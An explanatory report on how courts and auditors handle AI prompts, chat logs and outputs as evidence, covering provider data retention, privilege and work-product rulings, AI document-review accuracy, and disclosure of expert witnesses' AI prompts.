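# Auditing AI-assisted work while protecting confidential reasoning

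## What is being checked, and what is being kept private?

AI-assisted work is any report, decision, search, proof or program that a person or organisation produces with the help of an AI system. Lawyers use AI to draft briefs, litigation teams to sort tens of thousands of documents, and researchers to decide which scientific papers to read. Others then have to rely on the result and may want to check it first. Broadly, an auditor is anyone who does that checking for others, such as an opposing party in a lawsuit, a court, a regulator or an outside evaluator.

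Auditors often ask for the process record as well as the finished work. This record is anything that shows how the work was done, including prompts, drafts, logs and sometimes the text a model wrote before its answer. But it may also contain a lawyer's strategy, a company's secrets or the medical details of someone unaware of the dispute.

Courts have both granted and refused requests for such records, even within one case. In copyright litigation against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, a magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to hand over millions of ChatGPT logs. Earlier she had refused to make the New York Times, which is suing OpenAI, hand over logs of its own use of AI. *Discoverability of AI Data* (Susskind, 2026) explains that she refused because the newspaper's logs were not relevant to the central issue and its lawyers would have needed more than 1,300 hours to go through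 some 80,000 entries. The privilege review alone would have cost about a million dollars, which would have paid lawyers to separate what the newspaper had to show from what it could withhold, not to check any of the work.

### The records, and who has them

National Law Review's *Is AI-Generated Content Discoverable?* (2026) names prompts, outputs and activity logs as the data that lawyers now ask for. The North Carolina Bar Association's *What Your Client Searches in AI Makes Headaches for Litigators* adds intermediate drafts, the provider's backend logs, and metadata about the user, the session and the computing environment. People also keep notes of their own. The usual set looks like this:

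| Record | What it contains | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | What the user typed, with any attached files | The user's account and, for a time, the AI provider |
| Outputs | The model's answers, including those the user threw away | The user's account and, for a time, the AI provider |
| Settings | Model version, standing instructions, cut-off scores | Whoever configured the tool: the user, a software vendor or the provider |
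| Failed attempts | Abandoned prompts, rejected drafts, searches that found nothing | The user, unless someone has deleted them; sometimes the provider |
| Activity logs | Who used the tool, when and how | The provider, and often the user's employer |
| Chain of thought | Text the model writes while working towards an answer | The provider; the user may see only a summary |
| Human notes | Comments, emails and memos on why someone accepted an output | The user's side only |

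Access to a chat record depends heavily on who has the copy. According to Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026), the US Stored Communications Act limits what a litigant can subpoena from a provider that is not part of the lawsuit, so the request often has to go to the user. This limit did not protect OpenAI in the copyright case because it was the defendant. Employers may also have access to their employees' chats, since OpenAI offers business and university customers a service that sends workspace logs to the customers' own tools for legal searches and monitoring.

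How long the provider keeps its copy depends on the product. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company keeps an ordinary conversation until the user deletes it, then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days unless security or legal duties require longer. For businesses that connect their own software to its models, OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar 30-day rule for these customers, but its *How long do you store my organization's data?* lists exceptions. If an automated classifier flags a conversation, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's score for up to seven. An auditor in year five could therefore learn that the company had flagged a chat but have no text to judge whether the flag was right.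 The user may also have a copy, since Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, stores session transcripts in plain text on the user's machine for 30 days by default.

Some business customers have contracts under which the provider keeps nothing, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about whether that was still safe. Anthropic began to require 30 days' retention for its most capable models. It argued that sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange separately and then discards it will miss the pattern. OpenAI accepted the point about patterns but proposed to receive only a narrow safety signal while customers kept control of the underlying text (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards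 with our customers* describes its scheme, in which customers can store the logs in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys, Anthropic's automated systems scan them, and any flags go to the customer's staff. The scheme entered public beta in November 2026 (Pogorelec, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, 2026). For auditors, this means that the fullest record of a large company's AI use may exist only at that company.

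### Checking the result and checking the process

An auditor can examine the finished work or how somebody did it. Which approach will catch an error depends on whether the error left evidence in the finished work.

Anyone can catch a false citation in a legal brief by looking up the case. The non-profit Free Law Project runs a free tool for this, backed by a database of more than 18 million citations. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had made up. Courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material, over 800 of them involving licensed lawyers, according to a count cited in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). The lawyer's prompts aren't needed to establish that a case doesn't exist, though they might help a judge decide how much blame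 the lawyer deserves.

Other faults are also visible in the brief but take more skill to spot. A real case may not support the point for which the brief cites it, and a checker has to read the case to find out. A later court may have overturned the case, and finding that out requires a citator, a service that tracks what became of each decision. The worst fault on Hicks's list is conceding a point or dropping a strong argument for no reason. A brief that does this looks like ordinary legal writing, and only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice.

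In a lawsuit, each side has to search its own files for material the other side has requested, and many firms use software for much of the reading. The other side receives only the documents selected, and nothing in them shows which relevant ones the software missed. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed a test in which the law firm Redgrave ran a generative AI review tool over 45,004 documents from an opioid industry archive. An expert read a random sample of 1,000 and judged 73 relevant. The tool had found 64 of those (87.7 per cent) and missed nine. If the sample is typical, the tool missed roughly 400 relevant documents in the whole set, though a sample this small leaves a wide margin of error.

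A sample from the whole collection, including the rejected documents, exposed the nine documents the tool had missed. The prompts played no part in this and remain confidential. An auditor who worries about omissions may therefore learn more from access to the rejected documents than from access to the prompts. The prompts could help show why the tool missed those documents and whether somebody had worded the request narrowly on purpose.

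The "one in eight" figure reflects disagreement about relevance as well as machine error. The first-pass human reviewers had rejected 34 per cent of the documents that the expert thought relevant, and Cormack and Grossman treat the expert as one more reader whose judgment others may reasonably dispute. The figure also depends on the cutoff for relevance. The tool came near 88 per cent only when the analysis counted documents the tool had labelled "marginal" or "error" as relevant. A stricter cutoff would have produced a smaller set, and the recipient could not have told from the documents alone which cutoff the sender had used.

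Science has the same problem. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) describes a literature search in which four screening workflows all excluded 209 of 1,131 records, so nobody retrieved the full papers. A later run with a different AI set-up kept 13 of the 209. The researchers rechecked those 13 titles and abstracts and found that 11 were clearly off topic and two deserved a full reading. Whether the other 196 held anything useful is unverified.

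Omissions like these can also affect human judgments. When an expert witness's team uses AI to choose the documents she reads, her report may describe those documents accurately and still rest on a skewed selection. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) covers a US judge's ruling that the prompts used to select documents are part of the basis for an expert's opinions. In that case, nobody had kept a complete set of the prompts.

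### Five reasons to keep the record private

Suppose a lawyer at a drug company asks a chatbot to help her assess a patient's complaint. She pastes in an email in which her managing director asks for advice, asks which of the company's arguments is weakest, describes an unpublished manufacturing step, proposes a theory she abandons ten minutes later, and leaves the patient's name in throughout. An auditor checking her final memo might reasonably ask for that chat, but five separate interests weigh against disclosing it.

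The managing director's request falls under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between client and lawyer made to obtain legal advice. The privilege exists because clients who expect their opponents to read what they tell a lawyer will leave out damaging facts and get worse advice. Courts are still deciding whether it applies when the communications go through a commercial chatbot.

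Her remark about the weakest argument is part of preparing for litigation, which US law protects as work product. Without that protection, one side could use the other's work instead of doing its own, and careful lawyers would stop writing things down. Protection is strongest for "opinion work product", material that reveals mental impressions or strategy. A prompt can reveal a lot about a lawyer's thinking, because the questions she asks show what worries her. The law firm Dechert notes that courts have accepted that prompts, and even AI settings, can qualify.

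The manufacturing step is a trade secret, meaning information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. Disclosure destroys that value, and no later order can restore it. AI providers and vendors also have secrets, which limit what outside checkers can learn. Cormack and Grossman could compare the review tool's accuracy with that of other methods, but they could not examine how Redgrave had developed its prompts. They also could not work out what the tool would cost on a larger collection, because the vendor declined to say how much it charged.

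The record also includes the theory she abandoned. People use chatbots to think, and Spencer Fane's *Prompts and Production* (2026) warns companies that employees brainstorm strategy in them without realising that every exchange leaves a record an opponent can demand. The case for protecting private deliberation rests on a prediction that people who expect an audience will stop asking awkward questions or will ask them where no record is kept. This prediction is empirical and could turn out to be weaker than its supporters assume.

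The patient, finally, has an interest in privacy but no say in any of this. The same was true of the ChatGPT users whose conversations became evidence in the copyright case. The judge thought that anonymising the logs and restricting their use protected those users' privacy well enough. That may have been right, but removing user names gives less protection to a person whose story would identify them anyway.

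These interests belong to different people. The company can give up its privilege, and the lawyer might not mind others seeing her discarded theory, but neither can consent on the patient's behalf. Each interest can also be used as an excuse. A company that wants to hide a careless search can call its prompts strategy or trade secrets, and an auditor who cannot see the prompts cannot tell whether the claim is honest.

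### What disclosure can mean

Much of the vocabulary comes from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant information. US federal rules limit discovery to unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and worth the burden of producing. Within those limits, and also outside the courts, disclosure can vary in what the holder shows, to whom, when, and how the recipient may use it.

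An auditor can be shown anything from the whole record to very little of it. Redaction removes selected information from a document before others see it. A party using a privilege log withholds documents but lists them, describing each well enough for the other side to test the claim that it is protected. In audits of AI models, the level of access also varies. Black-box access shows only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box access also shows its internals.

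The audience can be a single judge, who inspects disputed material privately (in camera review), or the public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes different levels of access to audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full audit report, and everyone else would get a summary or a redacted copy. Some material would go only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The paper's premise is that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them, so publishing more would not be enough to decide whether to trust a company.

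An auditor who sees the record while the work is going on can stop a mistake before it does harm, but also watches people deliberate. An auditor who comes later intrudes less, but needs somebody to have kept the record. A record can also be kept without being disclosed. In 2025 a court order made OpenAI retain consumer chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that this broke its privacy commitments to users. The order's demands ended that September, but the company continued to store chats dating from April to September, with access limited to a small legal and security team. It said in October that it was not giving them to anyone at that time.

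Limits on use usually come from a protective order, in which a court says who may see the material and what they may do with it. These orders can now also restrict the use of AI tools. In Morgan v. V2X, the court barred the parties from uploading confidential material to an AI tool unless the tool's provider is bound by contract not to train on it (Smith, 2026, *Morgan v. V2X, Inc. Decision Sets Precedent on AI Disclosure in Discovery*).

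Restricting disclosure in one way can make it possible to disclose more in another. The judge in the OpenAI case could order the release of millions of logs partly because the logs would be anonymous and a protective order would cover them. But a protective order cannot fully replace redaction, because it lets the recipient read the information and relies on the threat of punishment to deter misuse. A rival's engineer cannot forget a formula after reading it, which is one reason courts sometimes let only the other side's outside lawyers see such material.

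## Are AI prompts protected by legal privilege?

Attorney-client privilege usually doesn't cover a chat with a commercial AI tool, but American judges have often protected such chats as work product when someone wrote them to prepare for a lawsuit. Judges disagree about people who have a lawyer but use a chatbot without involving that lawyer. The American rulings so far come from trial courts. When Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) appeared in late July, no court of appeals had ruled on the question, so trial judges could still contradict one another.

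### Two tests, and two ways to lose protection

In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) applied the test for privilege that federal courts in New York use. A communication is privileged only if it is between a client and a lawyer, they meant to keep it confidential and did so, and its purpose was to get or give legal advice. Courts read these conditions narrowly because the privilege is an exception to the principle that a court should have all the relevant evidence.

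Work-product protection can apply even if no one communicated with a lawyer. In federal civil cases, Rule 26(b)(3) covers documents that a party or its representative prepares for trial or because it expects a lawsuit. It doesn't cover a report that a company would have written anyway in the ordinary course of business. The protection is easier to overcome than privilege. An opponent can get ordinary work product, but rarely opinion work product, by showing that it has a substantial need for the material and can't get the equivalent without undue hardship.

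Attorney-client privilege and work-product protection are also waived in different ways. A client who shows her lawyer's letter to a friend usually waives the privilege, because it protects only confidential communications. Work-product protection keeps a party's legal preparation from the other side, so a party usually waives it only by disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands. A federal appeals court drew this distinction in 1980 in a case against AT&T, and judges now cite it in disputes over chatbots.

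Attorney-client privilege is hard to claim for AI prompts because they go to the company that runs the chatbot, and because the chatbot is not a lawyer. Littiece Jones, a litigant, had ChatGPT open while Delta Air Lines' lawyers were questioning her under oath. According to Damien Charlotin's database of rulings on AI use, she cited attorney-client privilege when they asked whether she was typing into it, although she had no attorney. The judge barred her from using AI to answer questions. The provider's access matters much less for work product, because the provider is rarely the opposing party.

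A lawyer's own prompts are the easiest case. Their protection dates to August 2024, when a federal court in California held in Tremblay v. OpenAI, a copyright suit by authors, that prompts written by counsel were opinion work product because they contained counsel's mental impressions. The plaintiffs' lawyers had been testing ChatGPT, so their prompts were already on OpenAI's servers. Arnold & Porter's *The Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege, and Discovery* (2026) describes this level of protection as near-absolute and notes that another California court followed the same approach in 2025, in Concord v. Anthropic. The idea predates chatbots, as an appeals court in 1985 protected a lawyer's selection of documents from a collection of thousands.

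### Heppner and his 31 documents

Federal prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, an executive, of defrauding investors in GWG Holdings of more than $150 million. In 2025, after he had received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target, he used Claude to write reports on what the government might charge and how he might answer. His lawyers had not suggested this. FBI agents arrested him that November and seized papers and devices from his home. His lawyers then claimed privilege over about 31 documents in the seized material that recorded his exchanges with Claude. They argued that he had given Claude information he learned from counsel, had made the documents in order to talk to counsel, and had later shared the contents with counsel.

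Rakoff ruled for the government at a hearing on 10 February 2026 and published his reasons a week later. He found that the privilege claim failed at least two of the three conditions, and that Claude not being a lawyer was enough to defeat it. Some commentators had argued that typing into a chatbot is more like using a cloud word processor than talking to somebody. Rakoff replied that using a word processor doesn't make a document privileged either, and that every recognised privilege depends on a trusting human relationship, in this case with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client.

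The chats were also not confidential. Under Anthropic's privacy policy of February 2025, the company collected users' inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training, and could disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. It could disclose them in connection with a legal dispute even without a subpoena. Rakoff distinguished the documents from confidential notes that a client makes for a meeting with a lawyer, because Heppner had first shared the equivalent of his notes with a third party.

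Rakoff found the purpose of the chats a closer question. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude for the express purpose of talking to them. But they had not asked him to, so Rakoff thought the relevant question was whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude. When prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it answered that it was not a lawyer and recommended finding one. Heppner later sent the results to his lawyers, but sending an unprivileged document to a lawyer does not make it privileged. Rakoff added in a footnote that if any of the information Heppner typed in had been privileged, he had waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic.

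Rakoff rejected the work-product claim because Heppner's lawyers had neither written the documents nor asked for them. He was willing to assume that Heppner had been preparing for litigation, but he read the decisions of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, as protecting lawyers' thinking. Heppner's lawyers also conceded that the documents did not reflect their strategy when Heppner made them, though they affected it later.

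Rakoff did not rely on Anthropic's privacy policy for that second holding, which summaries of the case often miss. For example, Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) describes Heppner as a ruling that sharing material with AI waives work product. Rakoff did not reach the question of work product waiver because he thought there was no work product to waive. A more private AI tool would therefore not have saved this part of Heppner's claim, although a request from his lawyers might have.

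### People who act as their own lawyer

On the same day as Rakoff's hearing, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti (2026) refused a very similar demand in Michigan, in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc*. Sohyon Warner was representing herself in an employment case, and the defendants wanted everything concerning her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Patti's first reason was that they had asked 18 days after discovery closed. In the alternative, he found that the material was barely relevant, if at all, and not worth the burden of producing. He also found that it was protected as work product, and that a person without a lawyer may claim that protection for herself.

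The defendants argued that Warner had waived this protection by using ChatGPT. Patti answered that waiver requires disclosure to an adversary, or in a way likely to reach one, and that AI programs are "tools, not persons". His conclusion did not depend on that widely quoted phrase. OpenAI was not Warner's opponent, so telling it her strategy would probably not have been a waiver even if ChatGPT had been a person. Proskauer's *Michigan Federal Court Protects AI-Assisted Litigation Work Product* points out that Patti did not examine ChatGPT's terms of service.

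A practical argument supports Patti's ruling better. He agreed with Warner that the defendants' theory would destroy work-product protection "in nearly every modern drafting environment". Much ordinary writing software also runs on someone else's servers. Patti applied the same principle against Warner, who had asked for two of the defendants' internal investigation reports. He read them privately and ruled that she could not have them.

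Seven weeks later, in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.*, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026) reached a similar result in Colorado and explained it more fully. Archie Morgan, also without a lawyer, was suing V2X for discrimination. Braswell started from the text of Rule 26(b)(3), which mentions a "party" as well as a representative. Before 1970 some courts protected only what attorneys prepared, and the drafters amended the rule to change that. Courts have since protected the diaries and notebooks of people who represent themselves. These people get only ordinary protection, because the rule reserves the higher level for attorneys and other representatives.

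Braswell accepted that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic collect user data for training, but she didn't think users lose all privacy as a result. Google has access to millions of people's emails, and nobody concludes that Gmail users have given up confidentiality. She also thought an opponent was very unlikely to obtain the chats without a court order. Treating the risk of such an order as a waiver would defeat the protection.

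Morgan lost on one point, V2X's request that he name the AI tool he had used with its confidential documents. He argued that naming the tool would reveal his strategy, but he had the burden of explaining how and could not, so Braswell gave him ten days to name it. V2X could then find out where its documents had gone without learning what he had asked about them.

In June 2026 the plaintiffs in a New York business dispute subpoenaed OpenAI itself for the prompts, uploads and outputs of John Recchio, a defendant without a lawyer. Justice Rhonda Fischer (2026), in *Assini v Hayward*, found Braswell's reasoning persuasive and quashed the subpoena. New York protects material that a party prepares solely in anticipation of litigation, with an exception for substantial need like the federal one. Her brief opinion doesn't consider whether all of Recchio's chats met the "solely" condition, although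 the subpoena covered every prompt that mentioned the plaintiffs. She also told Recchio that his use of AI was frustrating the litigation and that breaking the court's AI rules could bring sanctions.

### Clients who already have a lawyer

Warner, Morgan and Recchio each represented themselves, but Kris Tate was a principal of Tate Group Automotive, which had lawyers. He used ChatGPT to work through the company's dispute with Legacy Automotive Capital. On 3 June 2026, Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court read the withheld conversations in private and ruled that most of them were work product. The Texas rule covers what a party prepares in anticipation of litigation as well as what a lawyer prepares. Dorfman also rejected the argument that using ChatGPT had waived the protection.

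Later that month, however, a Massachusetts judge denied protection in Shealy v. Seaside Investments. Earl Wade Shealy had received a letter about a possible loan default. He gave it and the deal documents to his romantic partner, Debbi Fields, who used ChatGPT to analyse them and draft a reply. Shealy had a lawyer for the transaction but consulted nobody. The judge followed Heppner and held that neither the prompts nor the output was protected unless counsel had directed the work.

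Epstein Becker Green's *Powerful Tool but Not an Attorney* reports that she also used Patti's phrase against the user, writing that AI is "a tool not a person" and that nothing it produces discloses the mental impressions of an attorney or other representative. That is too broad as a general claim, because a person writes the prompt, and a long answer about the weakest clause in a contract suggests that somebody was worried about that clause. In Shealy's case the point may not have mattered, because the judge had already decided that Fields was not his representative.

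### Do the rulings really conflict?

Arnold & Porter argue that Heppner and Warner are consistent because both judges applied the usual tests to different facts. This seems right for attorney-client privilege. Patti, Braswell, Fischer and Dorfman all relied on work product, and none of them held that a chatbot can replace a lawyer in a privileged conversation. Braswell also gave two reasons why Heppner did not control her case. Heppner was a criminal case, so the civil rule did not apply, and the defendant had acted apart from his lawyer, which a person without a lawyer cannot do.

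The judges do disagree about work product. Rakoff had to reject Shih v. Petal Card, an earlier case from his own court, to reach his result. In Shih, a magistrate judge let a civil plaintiff withhold communications without showing that any lawyer had directed the work. Rakoff's objection to that decision would apply in civil cases too. Braswell wrote that requiring counsel's involvement "finds no support in the rule's text". If she is right, a client with a lawyer should also win in a federal civil case.

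Heppner and Tate did much the same thing but got opposite results. The Texas Lawbook attributes the difference to how the two courts read their work-product rules. But the Texas rule covers material prepared "by or for a party", which is nearly the same wording as the federal civil rule, so the difference in wording explains less than it first appears to, at least for civil cases.

The best predictor of the outcome is whether the user had a lawyer and, for users who did, which court heard the case. The purpose of the chats doesn't explain the results, since Heppner, Tate and Warner were all preparing for a legal fight.

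### How much the choice of tool matters

Privilege requires confidentiality, so the provider's terms matter. A business contract that forbids training and disclosure would address Rakoff's second objection but not his first, since Claude would still not be a lawyer. However, Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it "might arguably" have worked like a highly trained professional who acts as the lawyer's agent. He cited United States v. Kovel, a 1961 case in which the Second Circuit extended the privilege to an accountant helping a lawyer. According to the National Law Review, the most important unresolved case is a client who uses a business AI tool at counsel's direction.

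A provider's right to train on chats should affect work-product protection only if it makes the chats likely to reach an opponent. Spencer Fane still expects people who use consumer tools on default settings to have a harder time claiming protection, and that could be right, since few judges have examined the providers' terms closely.

The UK's Upper Tribunal has been stricter with lawyers who upload client documents. In UK and R (Munir) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (November 2025), it observed that putting client letters into an "open source" tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain, breaches client confidentiality and waives privilege. It said "closed source" tools such as Microsoft Copilot could summarise documents without these risks.

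The tribunal was right to worry about confidentiality but misdescribed the technology. ChatGPT is not open source, and what a user types into it does not appear on the public internet unless somebody publishes it. The tribunal would have done better to ask what the provider's contract with the user allows it to do with the text. Rakoff asked that question and still found no confidentiality, so a more accurate analysis would not necessarily have helped the lawyer.

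The ruling matters for lawyers like the drug company's, who pasted her managing director's email into a chatbot. An opponent in Britain could cite Munir to argue that she had waived privilege in the email, and one in New York could cite Rakoff's footnote. Her questions about the weakest argument would be safer under Tremblay, provided she was preparing for litigation and not just handling a routine complaint.

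### The arguments over Heppner

The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the *Heppner* ruling on the basis that Heppner asked questions of a system that answered them. If he had talked through his defence with a well-informed friend, few people would expect the conversation to be privileged. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* compares his chats to a Google search and calls the holding unremarkable.

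There is also a good argument for the work-product half of the ruling. The doctrine lets lawyers prepare a case without the other side seeing their work, and disclosing these documents would not have revealed what Heppner's lawyers thought. Extending the protection would keep relevant evidence from the court for a purpose the doctrine was not meant to serve. A client who wants to use AI can also easily ask the lawyer first.

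McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) nonetheless calls the rejection of work product surprising. On Rakoff's reasoning, the same reports would not have been work product even if Heppner had written them by hand, because no lawyer had asked for them. Yet a defendant's notes on how to answer the charges look like an obvious example of preparing for litigation, and the civil rule expressly covers documents that a party prepares. The approach also creates an odd incentive to dismiss one's lawyer, because a person without a lawyer may get protection for her own preparation that a person with one would not.

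How prosecutors got the documents mattered too. Under a federal criminal rule, a defendant does not have to give the government documents he makes during the defence of his case when it requests discovery. Rakoff held that the rule did not apply because the FBI had seized the documents under a search warrant rather than requested them in discovery. They might have stayed private if agents had not seized them.

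The privilege holding is likely to last, since it depends on little more than Claude not being a lawyer. The work-product holding is weaker. Second Circuit decisions support it in criminal cases in New York, but a judge who adopts it in a civil case has to explain why a rule that mentions parties protects only their lawyers.

### What an opponent can still get

Even when chats are work product, the other side can learn much about how someone used AI. Dorfman ordered Tate's company to disclose all discovery material it had shared with ChatGPT, including documents under a protective order, and to produce the pages of chat that did not qualify as work product. The other side can also ask about the facts behind a protected document. Patti pointed out that Warner could have questioned the witnesses whose interviews she was not allowed to read. Expert witnesses' prompts fall under separate rules,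 as in the ruling that Minerva26 covers.

The next disputes may be over the exception for substantial need. Spencer Fane predicts that opponents will describe AI outputs as compilations of facts, which would get only ordinary protection. A chronology that a chatbot made from 500 emails might fit that description. But an opponent who already has the emails would struggle to show that making another chronology was an undue hardship.

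Uploading someone else's documents to an AI tool can break a protective order even when it waives no legal protection. Besides banning training, Braswell's order in Morgan requires the AI provider to agree by contract to limit disclosure to third parties and delete confidential material on request. The user must keep written proof of those terms. She acknowledged that this ruled out most free and cheap tools, which puts people without lawyers at a disadvantage.

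AI agents that can open files themselves make it harder to say what counts as uploading. Alan Tillman, defending himself in a trademark case brought by Airbnb, gave a desktop coding agent linked to his ChatGPT account access to a folder of Airbnb's confidential files. He argued that he had uploaded nothing, because the files had stayed on his own drive. On 2 December 2026, a Kansas magistrate judge ruled that giving the agent access was itself a submission and that Tillman had violated the protective order (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). On that reading, an opponent checking for a breach needs to know which folders the agent could open, and the user's prompts may not show that.

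## What must be shown when AI-assisted work becomes evidence?

A party that uses AI to prepare a case can usually keep its prompts private, but it loses some of that protection when it offers the result as evidence. Judges in Connecticut have ordered an environmental group to disclose the prompts that its expert witness's team used to select documents. A court in California ordered music publishers to disclose what their investigators had typed into Claude, including failed attempts. Neither order covered prompts that lawyers had written and kept to themselves.

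### Why relying on the work opens it up

Cross-examination is the main test of a witness in an American trial. The opposing lawyer asks how the witness knows something, what she left out, and whether another method would have given a different answer. Those questions are hard to ask well without some record of what she did.

A report can look sound even if its author started from the conclusion. *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026) describes an expert witness who used ChatGPT to write a report defending the manufacturer 3M in a $61 million lawsuit over an explosion that killed three people. The title comes from the expert's prompts. The report's arguments might still be right, and another expert could check them without seeing the prompts. But jurors deciding how far to trust the witness would want to know that the witness had asked ChatGPT for a particular answer.

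The US Supreme Court dealt with a human version of this problem in United States v. Nobles (1975). The defence wanted its investigator to testify about his interviews with two prosecution witnesses, while keeping his written report of those interviews private as work product. The Court held that by calling him as a witness, the defence had waived protection for the parts of the report that covered the subject of his testimony. Lawyers often say that a party can't use the same material as both a sword and a shield, meaning that it can't rely on the material in court and also withhold it from the other side.

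A federal evidence rule from 2008 limits the waiver. A party that deliberately discloses some protected material must disclose more only if the undisclosed material concerns the same subject and fairness requires a court to consider it all together. Most arguments about AI prompts in evidence are about how much undisclosed material meets these conditions.

### What an expert has to disclose

An expert whom a party hires to testify in a federal civil case must write a report, which the other side receives without having to request it. Rule 26 requires the report to give all of the expert's opinions, "the basis and reasons for them", and the facts or data she considered in forming them. She must also list her exhibits, qualifications, recent testimony and pay. Because "considered" is broader than "relied on", she must disclose a damaging study even if she read it and rejected it. The other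 side can then question her under oath before the trial, including about her methods.

The rule also protects drafts of the report, in any form, and most of the expert's communications with the lawyers who hired her. Those communications aren't protected where they concern her pay, facts or data the lawyers gave her and she considered, or assumptions they gave her and she relied on. An opponent can rarely get anything from an expert whom a party hires only for advice and doesn't plan to call as a witness.

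The protection for drafts and communications dates from 2010. Many courts had read the earlier rule as opening all of this material to the other side, and the committee that revised it had heard repeatedly that the results were bad. Lawyers became guarded with their own experts, and some hired a second set of experts who would never testify, so that they could talk freely. Experts also worked in ways meant to leave no record. The committee protected drafts and communications but left the other side free to ask how the expert had developed her opinions and what testing she had done.

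These rules don't clearly cover an expert's AI prompts. The protection for talks with counsel doesn't apply, because a chatbot isn't one of the lawyers who hired her. Whether a chat counts as a draft probably depends on what she asked for. The reply looks like a draft if she pasted in two pages of her report and asked for clearer wording, but not if she asked which of a million documents mention flooding.

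A strict reading could therefore give more protection to an expert who had a chatbot write her report than to one who only used it to search, although the first left much more of the work to the chatbot. Courts can avoid this result because, under the committee's notes, the protection for drafts doesn't block questions about the basis of an opinion.

### Naomi Oreskes and the missing prompts

Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), an environmental group based in Boston, sued Shell and related companies in Connecticut in 2021. CLF alleges that they failed to prepare a fuel terminal in New Haven for rising seas and stronger storms, so that a bad storm could wash oil and toxic chemicals into nearby waters and neighbourhoods. The case was first called Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil and is now also known by the name of another defendant, Equilon Enterprises. CLF hired Naomi Oreskes, a Harvard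 historian of science, to testify about what Shell knew of these risks and when.

Shell had handed over far more documents than Oreskes could read. Her research assistant, the computational scientist Alexander Kaurov, filtered them with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on a Microsoft cloud server that CLF says it rented for this case alone. According to CLF, the model returned lists of document numbers. Oreskes compared the tool to a sieve. She testified that she then read every document it had picked and that AI had generated nothing in her report.

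CLF served the report in May 2025. It disclosed that she had used AI and listed certain search terms and their frequencies. In August, CLF told Shell that nobody had stored the experimental prompts. Shell kept asking, and in December it asked the court to order CLF to produce the material or, failing that, to impose sanctions over evidence that CLF had not preserved, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil Co*. Kaurov said in a declaration that he had used prompts and outputs "interactively" and had not kept a complete log.

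On 18 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered CLF to disclose the prompts. The order was a short docket entry without a separate opinion. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert’s AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) sets out the three arguments he rejected.

CLF first argued that the prompts were outside the scope of discovery. Farrish answered that the other side may explore an expert's methodology, and that Oreskes's methodology included how she had narrowed Shell's documents to a workable set.

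CLF also argued that a prompt was a kind of note, and so was covered by the parties' August 2024 agreement putting experts' "notes, drafts, or communications" off limits. Farrish ruled that an agreement must be "quite clear" to block otherwise relevant discovery, and this one did not mention AI.

Finally, CLF argued that it had nothing left to produce because Oreskes had used "search terms" rather than prompts and Shell already had those terms. A court normally accepts a party's word that it has nothing more to produce. But Kaurov's own declaration had used the word "prompt", so Shell had evidence for its doubts.

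The distinction between search terms and prompts is important. Kelly Twigger, who runs the legal research company Minerva26, explains in *When Expert AI Prompts Become Evidence* that a language model has no separate mode for keywords and treats whatever it receives as a prompt. A user who wants to filter documents normally sends an instruction, such as "Read this document, decide whether it discusses sea-level rise, and list its number if it does." The search term, "sea-level rise", is only one part of that instruction. Changing "discusses" to "admits the danger of" would leave the search term the same but probably return different documents.

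Farrish ordered CLF to revise its answers after a diligent search and sign them, which would expose it to sanctions if the answers later proved false. He did not find that CLF was hiding prompts. CLF took its objection to the district judge, Vernon Oliver, and asked him to pause the order. E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI* reports that CLF argued the order would compel it to disclose material that did not exist. Oliver paused the order on 3 June.

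In November 2026 he overruled all of CLF's objections and affirmed the order in full. CLF has until 18 December to comply. The exact date of his ruling is unclear because Minerva26 says he signed it on 6 and 11 November but dates the decision to 20 November in its case timeline.

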